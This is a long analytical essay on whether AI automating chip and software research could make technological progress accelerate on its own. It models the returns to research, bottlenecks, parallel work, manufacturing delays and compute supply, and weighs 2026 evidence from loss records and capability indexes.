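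Forethought's estimate and the 2026 model share an author and rely on the same r of 5, so they shouldn't be counted as two separate findings that chip research clears the threshold. If that number is wrong, both are wrong in the same direction. Ord warns more generally that returns above 1 over some range are evidence that growth will keep accelerating, but can't prove it, because returns may change later. Near the threshold, even small measurement errors can turn a forecast of acceleration into one of slowdown.

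### How soon growth becomes fast

Crossing the threshold doesn't determine the initial growth rate or how quickly growth then rises. Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with simulations fitted to recent trends in AI. The table gives the number of years until the equations reach a singularity, where output becomes infinite. The middle column is the sum of the four terms in the condition, calculated with the returns above.

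| Automation | Sum of the four terms | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent everywhere | about 1.1 | 16 |
| 20 percent everywhere | about 1.5 | 9 |
| All of software research, 5 percent of the rest | about 1.3 | 6 |

Moving from 15 to 20 percent saves seven years. Software is the fastest scenario, even though it doesn't clear the threshold by the widest margin. It already improves quickly, and an acceleration that starts from a high growth rate takes less time to become dramatic. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year, while chips deliver perhaps 40 to 50 percent more compute per dollar each year.

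Closer to the threshold, output may take much longer to diverge, possibly many decades, according to Davidson and colleagues. Growth can also rise a lot below the threshold. They estimate that automating 8 percent of all tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate, which would then stay constant.

For chips alone, the law of motion shows how slow a narrow crossing would be. Assume that β is 0.2 and λ is 1, that the budget and the number of human researchers stay fixed, and that the first doubling of price-performance takes two years in every case. AI's share of the research then makes the following difference:

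| AI's share of hardware research | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Years until chips improve twice as fast | Speed-up by the time chips are 50 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | the same | never | none |
| 25 percent | 0.97 times | 29 | 1.2 times |
| 50 percent | 0.81 times | 5.3 | 3.2 times |
| 100 percent | 0.57 times | 2.3 | 23 times |

At 25 percent, price-performance would have to improve a millionfold before its growth rate doubled. Today's transistor technology probably has room for only about a 50-fold gain in efficiency, and after that gain chips would be improving just 1.2 times as fast as at the start. A chip industry that barely crossed the threshold would therefore reach physical limits before the acceleration became noticeable. Even the bottom rows are too fast, because they leave out manufacturing delays. Ord notes that some cycles of the loop,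 such as designing a successor to today's most advanced lithography, can take decades.

Progress can also become very fast without continuing to accelerate. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed there, each year would bring as much progress as humans would make in a decade. Even if r is below 1, which rules out endless acceleration, there could still be a large jump in speed when AI first takes over a field.

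The starting speed of the chip technology loop may therefore depend on earlier progress in software. Forethought considers three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, the software and chip technology loops together are too weak to accelerate progress, which speeds up only after robots can build factories, starting from about its 2020 to 2024 pace. In the bumpy scenario, better software rapidly brings a gain equivalent to about a thousand times more compute, then progress slows, and chip technology takes over from a slow start. In the rapid scenario, software brings at least a millionfold gain within months, and the resulting AI can shorten the delays in making chips and building factories, so the hardware loops are already fast when they begin.

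## What could hold back acceleration even if chip research pays well?

Even with an r of 5, progress could fail to accelerate if people have to keep doing some of the research, or if large numbers of AI researchers can't usefully work at the same time. Both problems reduce the research effort that better chips provide. Slow manufacturing and shortages of money, power or factory equipment mainly lengthen each trip around the chip technology loop, which postpones acceleration but usually doesn't prevent it.

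### Tasks that AI can't do

An AI share of 20 percent is enough at an r of 5 only if more work on AI's tasks can always make up for a lack of work on the others. Chip research is probably less flexible. A thousand proposals for a better transistor help little if the laboratory can test only ten. Test capacity is then a bottleneck, because other inputs can't replace it and a shortage of it limits the research as a whole.

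Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on a research field depends mainly on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. A standard economic model of work that consists of many tasks combines all three in one formula. When AI labour grows by 1 percent, research effort grows by η percent, where

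η = 1 / (1 + x^(1/θ) · (C/L)^((1−θ)/θ)), with x = (1 − f)/f

AI performs the fraction f of the tasks, so x is the number of tasks left to people for each task that AI does. C is the amount of AI labour and L the amount of human labour, in the same units. The elasticity of substitution, θ, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. The 20 percent threshold assumes that θ = 1, in which case η always equals f. If θ is below 1, η shrinks as AI labour outgrows human labour. When θ is near zero, the speed of progress depends only on the task that gets the least work.

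Suppose AI does half of the tasks and θ is 0.5. Then x is 1, and the formula simplifies to η = 1/(1 + C/L). Chip progress accelerates only while η · r_H is above 1.

| AI labour relative to human labour | η | η · r_H, if r_H is 5 | Research effort, relative to the same people without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 percent | 2.5 | 2 times |
| 4 times | 20 percent | 1 | 3.2 times |
| 10 times | 9 percent | 0.45 | 3.6 times |
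| 100 times | 1 percent | 0.05 | 3.96 times |

The loop falls below the threshold once AI labour exceeds four times human labour. No amount of AI labour could raise research effort above four times what people achieve alone. That gain is possible because people can concentrate on half of the tasks while AI does the other half.

This result depends heavily on θ. At θ = 0.9, η is still 37 percent when AI labour is 100 times human labour, and the loop stays above the threshold until that ratio reaches about 260,000. The θ of chip research is unknown, so the formula shows how a bottleneck could stop acceleration but can't be used to predict whether it would.

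The same reasoning applies if L stands for test wafers and laboratory equipment instead of people. Forethought's estimate that 1 percent more thinking adds 0.6 percent to research effort could then be right at first and much too high later, when there is far more thinking but not much more equipment.

Davidson and colleagues have a good reply to this argument. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if tasks are automated fast enough. Under the formula, η stays constant if x · (C/L)^(1−θ) does, so x has to fall by (1 − θ) percent for each 1 percent rise in AI labour relative to human labour. At θ = 0.5, the number of tasks left to people for each task that AI does has to halve with every fourfold increase in AI labour. The table shows the share of tasks that AI must perform, at θ = 0.5, to keep the chip loop above the threshold.

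| AI labour relative to human labour | Share needed if r_H is 5 | Share needed if r_H is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33 percent | 50 percent |
| 10 times | 61 percent | 76 percent |
| 100 times | 83 percent | 91 percent |
| 1,000 times | 94 percent | 97 percent |
| 10,000 times | 98 percent | 99 percent |

If AI eventually does everything, x is zero, η is 100 percent and the bottleneck disappears.

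Automation can spread this fast for a while. Anthropic's figures for the automation of its own research rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months, which implies that x fell from 99 to below 3. But those are software tasks, and probably the easier ones. The last few percent of chip research include handling wafers and repairing machines, which require capable robots.

Economic history offers support for both sides. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that machines' productivity on individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation's main benefit, they argue, comes from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. That agrees with the reply, since the gains continue as long as tasks keep moving to machines. In the meantime, the tasks people still do hold growth back, and these are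 the "weak links" in the paper's subtitle, *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*.

### Too many researchers at once

If AI can do every task, the law of motion implies that enough AI researchers could immediately make chips improve at any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this implausible. Doubling the number of factories can always double output because the new factories can do the same work as the old ones, but a research team that repeats another team's work adds no useful result. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different parts, do the parts at the same time and combine the results.

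Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and counts software that coordinates teams of AI agents among them. In his model, useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that parallelization technology can absorb.

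He thinks a lack of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past. If so, we can learn little about the other limit from historical data. The r of about 5 comes from decades in which research effort grew by 6.8 percent a year, slowly enough for the industry to learn how to organize each addition. We can't infer from it what would happen if effort doubled every few months.

Trammell distinguishes three cases, which the law of motion can express in numbers. Let the number of AI researchers who can usefully work at once rise by p percent for each 1 percent improvement in chips. With a fixed budget, the number available rises by 1 percent. If λ is 1 and β is 0.2, the cases look like this:

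| Parallelization technology | Example | Each doubling relative to the last | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps up with the number of researchers | p = 1 | 0.57 times | The usual acceleration |
| Falls behind the researchers but stays ahead of the rising difficulty | p = 0.5 | 0.81 times | Slower acceleration |
| Only matches the rising difficulty | p = 0.2 | the same | Faster growth, perhaps, but no lasting acceleration |

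Chip research has a wide margin if β is 0.2, because p only has to exceed β. If r is 2, β is 0.5 and the margin is much smaller.

Trammell expects two obstacles in AI research. The first is that experiments have serial depth, meaning that some steps must wait for the results of others. This problem is severe for chips, because a wafer must go through its manufacturing steps in order. A laboratory can process many experimental wafers at once, but this doesn't finish any of them sooner. The second is that researchers have to coordinate. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, that communication in a team grows with the square of its size. Ten researchers form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and 100 form 4,950.

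AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. Copies of a model can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to bring a large but limited one-time jump in how many can work together. He also notes that AI could speed up research by becoming more intelligent, not just more numerous. Today's copies tend to think alike, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually train copies to differ more than human colleagues do. He still thinks that automating research would probably produce a technological explosion, but he objects that the usual evidence for one leaves out a quantity nobody has estimated.

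To estimate this limit, he proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. Researchers would measure how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Because every group starts from the same point and has the same amount of time, differences between them would reflect the returns to parallel work rather than the growing difficulty of the problem. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit moves.

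Several experiments from 2026 come close to this. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel did no better than one at improving the training of a small language model, a task close to Trammell's example. The four agents did do better than one on three other tasks, by 21 percent in one case.

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, gave between 1 and 1,024 agents six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch. The agents had no manager. They chose their own subtasks, posted what they found and merged their code. On the five hardest programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19 percent with one agent to 29 percent with 128. On one of these programs, the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 34 percent with one agent to 51 percent with 128 and 55 percent with 1,024.

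Their data also allow a rough estimate of λ. On pandoc, 8 agents first passed 30 percent of the tests at the 90-minute mark, and 128 agents at the 30-minute mark. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast:

λ ≈ ln(3) / ln(16) ≈ 0.4

With β at 0.2, this would make r about 2, still above the threshold. But it is one program, and rebuilding existing software differs from discovering something new.

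How the agents work together makes a large difference. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, divided 100 agents in different ways and kept the best result. When all of them worked separately, the first 50 provided 81 to 100 percent of the gain from all 100. A single large team did worse with 100 agents than with 64 on all four tasks where they tried it. Ten teams of ten beat the single team by 8 to 30 percent on those tasks, and across all 12 tasks the ten teams scored 27 percent higher on average than separate agents.

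Their explanation is statistical. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N independent attempts is about

μ + σ · √(2 · ln N)

Picking the best of many attempts gives a result above the average, but this gain grows slowly, from 3.0 standard deviations with 100 attempts to only 4.3 with 10,000. Agents working separately get this gain, but their average result is low. One large team has a higher average without this gain, and many small teams get most of both benefits. Teams did worse when a manager assigned the work.

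Training helps as well. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model that practiced working in organizations with up to eight hired copies of itself. Working in such an organization improved its score by 3.6 points on average, while two models without this practice lost 2.7 and 5.2 points, though they were also less familiar with the software. Parallelization is evidently improving, and AI developers are working on it directly.

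Under the much less favorable scaling law in *AIRA_2* (2026), performance depends on the logarithm of the number of agents. If the speed of all chip research rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers, N, then 1 percent more researchers would increase that speed by 1/ln(N) percent. At N = 148 the increase is 0.2 percent, which equals β, and with more researchers than that, progress would no longer accelerate. But the industry has long employed far more than 148 researchers, on thousands of separate problems. Experiments in which every agent works on the same problem probably understate how useful large numbers would be across a whole industry.

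### How much faster could a cycle get?

A better chip can't help research until a factory has made it. The table lists the approximate time a new AI chip takes at each stage of the loop. The design time is the midpoint of the usual 18 to 24 months, and the time for the last stage is Forethought's estimate. The times for the two stages in between are rough allowances for a difficult chip.

| Stage | Today | If design took no time |
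|---|---|---|
| Design, up to tape-out | 21 months | 0 |
| Manufacturing the first chips | 4 months | 4 months |
| Testing them and correcting faults | 6 months | 6 months |
| Making as many as are already in use | 12 months | 12 months |
| Whole cycle | 43 months | 22 months |

If AI made design instant, the loop would run not quite twice as fast. Under Amdahl's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* applies to AI-assisted work, the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If AI also cut testing and correction from six months to two, the cycle would take 18 months, more than 40 percent of its present length.

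Faster chip design would sometimes save no time, because engineers can design a chip while they wait for a factory to be built or re-equipped. Epoch AI estimates that adding new equipment to an existing factory takes about two years, because the machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive and staff then have to install them and learn to use them. A new cutting-edge factory takes four to five years.

Rapid growth in the stock of AI chips makes replacing the installed ones less of an obstacle. If AI computing power doubles every seven months, chips less than a year old supply about 70 percent of it, although many of them have an older design. Companies also design one generation while factories make the previous one, so new generations can arrive every two years even if each takes more than three. But an AI system that needs the new chips to run can't help design them.

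### What delay does to the feedback

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out how such a delay affects a self-improving system. His formula gives a reproduction number, which plays the same role as the neutron number in Yudkowsky's reactor comparison:

R_AI = χ · a / σ

The recursive gain a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, and χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment. σ now stands for how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements multiply only if R_AI is above 1. In the law of motion, σ corresponds to β and χ · a to λ, so R_AI is the same as r when AI does all the research.

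The delay τ doesn't appear in the formula. Burtsev shows that it has no influence on whether feedback amplifies itself, only on how fast. Suppose an unexpected discovery puts chips 1 percent ahead of schedule. At best, this lead grows by a factor of R_AI in each cycle, so its growth rate can't exceed

ln(R_AI) / τ

More research brings the rate closer to this limit, but only a shorter cycle or a larger R_AI can raise the limit. The next table applies Burtsev's equation to chips, assuming that AI does all the research, r is 5, λ is 1 and price-performance now doubles every two years.

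| Delay | Time for a small lead to double at today's pace | Shortest possible doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 years | no limit |
| 22 months | 3.9 years | 9 months |
| 43 months | 4.9 years | 18 months |

At today's pace, a full cycle of 43 months roughly halves the speed of the feedback, and making design instant would recover less than half of the lost speed. Delay matters even more if r is only slightly above 1. With an r of 1.2 and a delay of 43 months, a lead would take at least about 13 years to double, and by then chips may be close to their physical limits.

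Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. In one of Burtsev's simulations R_AI never reaches 1, yet feedback shortens the time to a distant level of ability from 96 to 74 years. (He chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not as a forecast.)

His model also covers several organizations that learn from each other. Like software and hardware research, they can cross the threshold together even if none of them could alone. The model suits the chip industry, where Nvidia, TSMC and ASML each control only part of the loop. But any company that is slow to pass on its advances can hold up the rest.

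### Money, power and machines

More chips cost more, and large projects take longer to build. Epoch AI argued that compute growth would therefore soon slow, with each tenfold increase adding about a year to the time between planning a project and using it.

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | half a year |
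| $3 billion | A data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data center and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | A new cutting-edge factory | 4–5 years |

Lead times matter so much because investors are unsure of the returns. They pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait to see what the resulting AI earns, and then decide about the next, rather than paying for a thousandfold increase at once. The longer each project takes, the longer they wait before deciding. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. OpenAI's stock of compute, worth over $15 billion in 2025, was growing 2.2-fold a year. That pace would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moved the date to about 2035.

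The lead times can be shortened. The company xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years is normal. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and robots might eventually speed up construction. Investors could also commit sooner if better tests predicted what a larger model would earn. Epoch AI considered these points and still expected a slowdown, though each tenfold increase might add only four months of lead time.

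So far funding has continued, and factory capacity is the tighter limit. In June 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that demand for AI chips had outstripped supply and that the company was speeding up its expansion (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). He expected catching up to take a long time but told shareholders he would keep prices stable (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time*). When chips are scarce and prices stay stable, buyers have to wait, so performance per dollar at list prices overstates how much compute they can actually get.

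Chipmaking equipment is now a bigger constraint than factory buildings. A finished factory can't produce chips until its machines arrive and work reliably. TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026) describes a December ceremony for TSMC's fifth Arizona factory, where Wei, the CEO, told customers he had no more wafers to share and jokingly blamed the equipment makers in the audience. ASML, which has no competitor for its most advanced machines, expects to fall short of demand through 2028.

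Supplying electricity also takes time. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, and the next generation of data centers needs more than 1,000. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, according to Epoch AI. Meta's Hyperion data center, at more than 1,500 megawatts, has a total lead time of four to five years.

Burtsev models this kind of shortage as a cap on the AI that people can deploy, separate from R_AI. In his example, a much more capable level of AI needs 100 times the compute of an earlier level. If infrastructure grows by 25 percent a year, a hundredfold increase takes about two decades. At the recent pace of doubling every seven months, it takes about four years.

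The chip technology loop still works when chips are scarce. The threshold of r = 1 already assumes a fixed budget, and a fixed supply of wafers works much the same way, with performance per wafer in place of performance per dollar. If every factory is at capacity, a design that gets twice the performance from each wafer still doubles the number of AI researchers that new chips can run, and the shortage makes that design more valuable.

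Shortages of factory capacity can lower the returns in two ways. Factories use the same scarce machines for experiments and for production, so a busy manufacturer may give its researchers fewer test wafers, which further limits what extra thinking can achieve. Shortages also weaken the economic loop. If extra spending only raised the price of chips, the terms for production and for research in the rest of the economy would drop out of the condition for explosive growth. At an r_H of 5 and an r_S of 1, AI would then have to do 17 percent of the work in software and hardware research, compared with 13 percent if money could always buy more chips. The threshold would stay at 17 percent only while factories could not expand.

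## Has AI progress begun to accelerate by itself, and how could one tell?

By several measures, AI has improved faster since 2024, and OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows a much sharper break in early 2026. But no public data show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, which would require progress to speed up while outside inputs stayed fixed. Those inputs have grown quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025 and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

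### More feedback or more spending?

The law of motion shows why growing inputs make feedback hard to detect. If research effort grows at a rate of g_R and the technology at a rate of g_A, the technology's growth rate itself changes each year by the fraction

λ · g_R − β · g_A

Progress speeds up whenever this is positive, whether the additional effort comes from AI or from a larger budget. If λ and β are both 1, and research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, progress is steady. If companies then expand so fast that effort grows tenfold a year, progress speeds up until algorithmic efficiency also grows tenfold a year. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that AI was improving itself, although only the budgets had changed.

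Such a surge can last for years. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has grown faster than the world's total, and that the leading developers together probably still use less than half of the world's AI compute. These developers can keep taking a larger share for a few more years before their growth depends on how many chips the world makes.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of 4 to 10 times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Overfeed.news reports that Pachocki expects further transformative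 abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old pace and less than six months at the new one.

Scaling laws predict the opposite pattern, since steadily growing compute should bring smaller and smaller drops in loss. One can convert the two slopes into growth in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is unknown, but suppose it is between 0.3 and 0.5 and the exponent from the corrected Chinchilla fit applies. Starting from a loss of 0.9, effective compute would then have to grow 5- to 16-fold a year to match the new pace, compared with only 1.2- to 1.4-fold for the old one.

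On this rough calculation, the slow period is as strange as the fast one. By public estimates, algorithmic efficiency in pretraining has grown about threefold a year, so loss should have fallen faster than it did even if OpenAI had never enlarged its training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI's models improved almost entirely through later stages of training and reasoning.

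This fits an explanation that doesn't involve feedback. According to *gw's Shortform* (2026), OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026, close to the break in the trend, in similar terms. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but considers this the leading explanation. If it is right, loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has caught up.

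Anthropic's loss record somewhat supports this. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat, as Techkoll reports. The two companies use different test data, so one can compare the shapes of their curves but not the values.

Measurement error could also explain part of the break. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the record may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, so loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well. That would hide some of the progress around 2024 and make the earlier trend look too flat. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

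### What loss leaves out

Pachocki proposed that developers use loss to agree on limits to how fast they advance. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author on the 2020 scaling-law study, welcomed the data but objected to basing limits on loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable. He also warns that a limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

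Good evidence supports the first objection. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability while hardly changing loss. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but score 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's capability index. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that when loss stays the same, the index scores of open-weight reasoning models rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. About half of the progress among these models would therefore not show up in a record of loss.

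Loss can also fall without a matching jump in measured ability. METR researchers found no break in trend in early 2026 in Epoch AI's index or in METR's own. They tentatively suggest that models differ in how well they use a long written answer, so better reasoning can raise test scores while loss stays flat, and loss can improve without scores rising much faster than before. The tests may also be at fault. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

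### What the capability indexes show

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before, with the pace changing in April 2024. The length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40 percent faster in October 2024.

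If AI progress were feeding on itself, a graph of capabilities over time should keep bending upward, whereas a useful new method would change its slope once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to early data, including a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checks how well each predicts later data. Using one straight line for reasoning models and another for other models worked best on three of four measures. Reasoning models brought a single jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models. Several curves that keep bending upward also did well on individual measures, so they can't be ruled out.

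Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning therefore works well. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

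METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on Anthropic's version of the index. METR thought that AI had probably caused much of this second acceleration but had no decisive evidence (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. In this account, the 2024 break in the industry's trend was a break in OpenAI's trend, and Anthropic's models didn't start improving faster at that time. Each company has had one speed-up of about twofold, so Anthropic's may have come from the same move to large-scale reinforcement learning, made a year later. The objection is strong because it explains both breaks with one cause, and coding agents were too weak in 2024 to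 have caused the first, though they could still have contributed to the second.

Compute can distort these comparisons too. Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single data point and might owe its performance to an unusually large increase in training compute, which the company could not keep repeating. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows that raising the compute limit on a test also changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

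In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company credited this to more compute and organizational investment. In late November, however, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building newer models a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

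Both statements may be true. If AI supplied most of the extra research effort that a steady pace requires, it would be a major factor even though the growth rate stayed the same.

### Separating algorithms from compute

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. Such a chart would show how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs. Kaplan supplied some of this information for Anthropic, which trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that were the best available at the time. Outside estimates of these models' compute have usually been too high. Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains.

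This makes it less likely that larger training runs explain Anthropic's progress, but it doesn't explain why the algorithms improved. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its 2024 research compute for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not go directly into a product. A larger compute budget can therefore also lead to better algorithms.

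Outsiders can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they calculate it from the part of a model's improvement that added compute doesn't explain. If a model uses ten times the compute of an older one but performs as well as the old methods would have with thirty times, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Economists measure productivity growth the same way, as the growth left over after accounting for added workers and machines. Any error in the compute estimate causes an error in the efficiency estimate. If the new model really used only five times the compute, efficiency rose sixfold.

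"Algorithms" in this sense includes better training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 44 over six years, or a factor of about 1.9 per year. Some of this gain may be hard to repeat, since Cunningham and colleagues think filtering the pretraining text gives a one-time boost.

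The calculation goes wrong if new methods help large models more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining grew about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models. A single figure for algorithmic progress is therefore meaningful only if the scale is stated.

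Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of why this matters for feedback. The usual model takes capability to be A · T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Suppose it is actually

capability = min(A, T) · T

In this case, improving algorithms beyond what the available compute can use adds nothing. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 leaves capability at 100. As long as compute kept growing, the record would show steady algorithmic progress. An AI system that then took over the research with a fixed amount of compute would soon stop making progress.

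On a more hopeful reading of the same evidence, researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected to have more compute, and they had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed amount. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have reason to look for such methods, but the historical data can't show how much they would find.

### A threshold for software

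Cunningham and colleagues also tried to calculate whether AI already improves its own software fast enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition follows one trip around the loop:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The returns to research are r in the growth model, and the other two factors are elasticities. Progress accelerates if better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds research effort, and that effort improves algorithms by more than the original gain.

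They set r at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They calculate growth in research effort as an average of growth in researchers and growth in compute for experiments, weighted by how much companies spend on each. For the last factor they use 6.5, the slope of Epoch AI's index against the natural logarithm of training compute. At that slope, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to the index, and multiplying it by ten adds about 15. They assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as an equal gain in compute.

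One more index point then takes about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. At an r of 1, that gain requires about 15 percent more research effort. Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration only if each point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

For the actual figure, they compare two Claude models that are 16 points apart: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside the company's coding agent, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is

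ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09

or 9 percent per point, well below the threshold. The table applies the same calculation to other estimates they cite, as though each covered the same 16 points.

| Estimate of how much AI raised productivity | Gain per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times (low end of METR's survey of technical workers) | 2 percent |
| 2 times (high end of the same survey) | 4 percent |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 9 percent |
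| 8 times (code merged per Anthropic engineer) | 13 percent |
| about 12 times | 15 percent, the threshold |

Even the eightfold rise in merged code falls short, and it almost certainly overstates the gain in research. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that the rise implies a more than twofold gain for individual researchers.

But each figure is an average over the whole period, while the condition depends on the gain from the newest point. If the gain per point started at zero, rose steadily and averaged 9 percent, it would now be about 17 percent, already above the threshold. If the true overall gain were only twofold, the newest point would add about 9 percent with the same steady rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is rising. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64 percent of cases, up from 50 percent for the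 Claude models of 2025.

### How firm are the three numbers?

The estimate of how research effort responds to capability is by far the weakest of the three. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it. The 9 percent figure rests on a survey in which people judged their own productivity, and Cunningham's team thinks the fourfold gain is very likely too high. The survey also appeared with Mythos Preview, a different model from the one used to count the 16 points.

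*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that if engineers work 1.6 times as fast, overall AI progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineers do only some of the work, experiments also need compute, and better algorithms account for only perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress.

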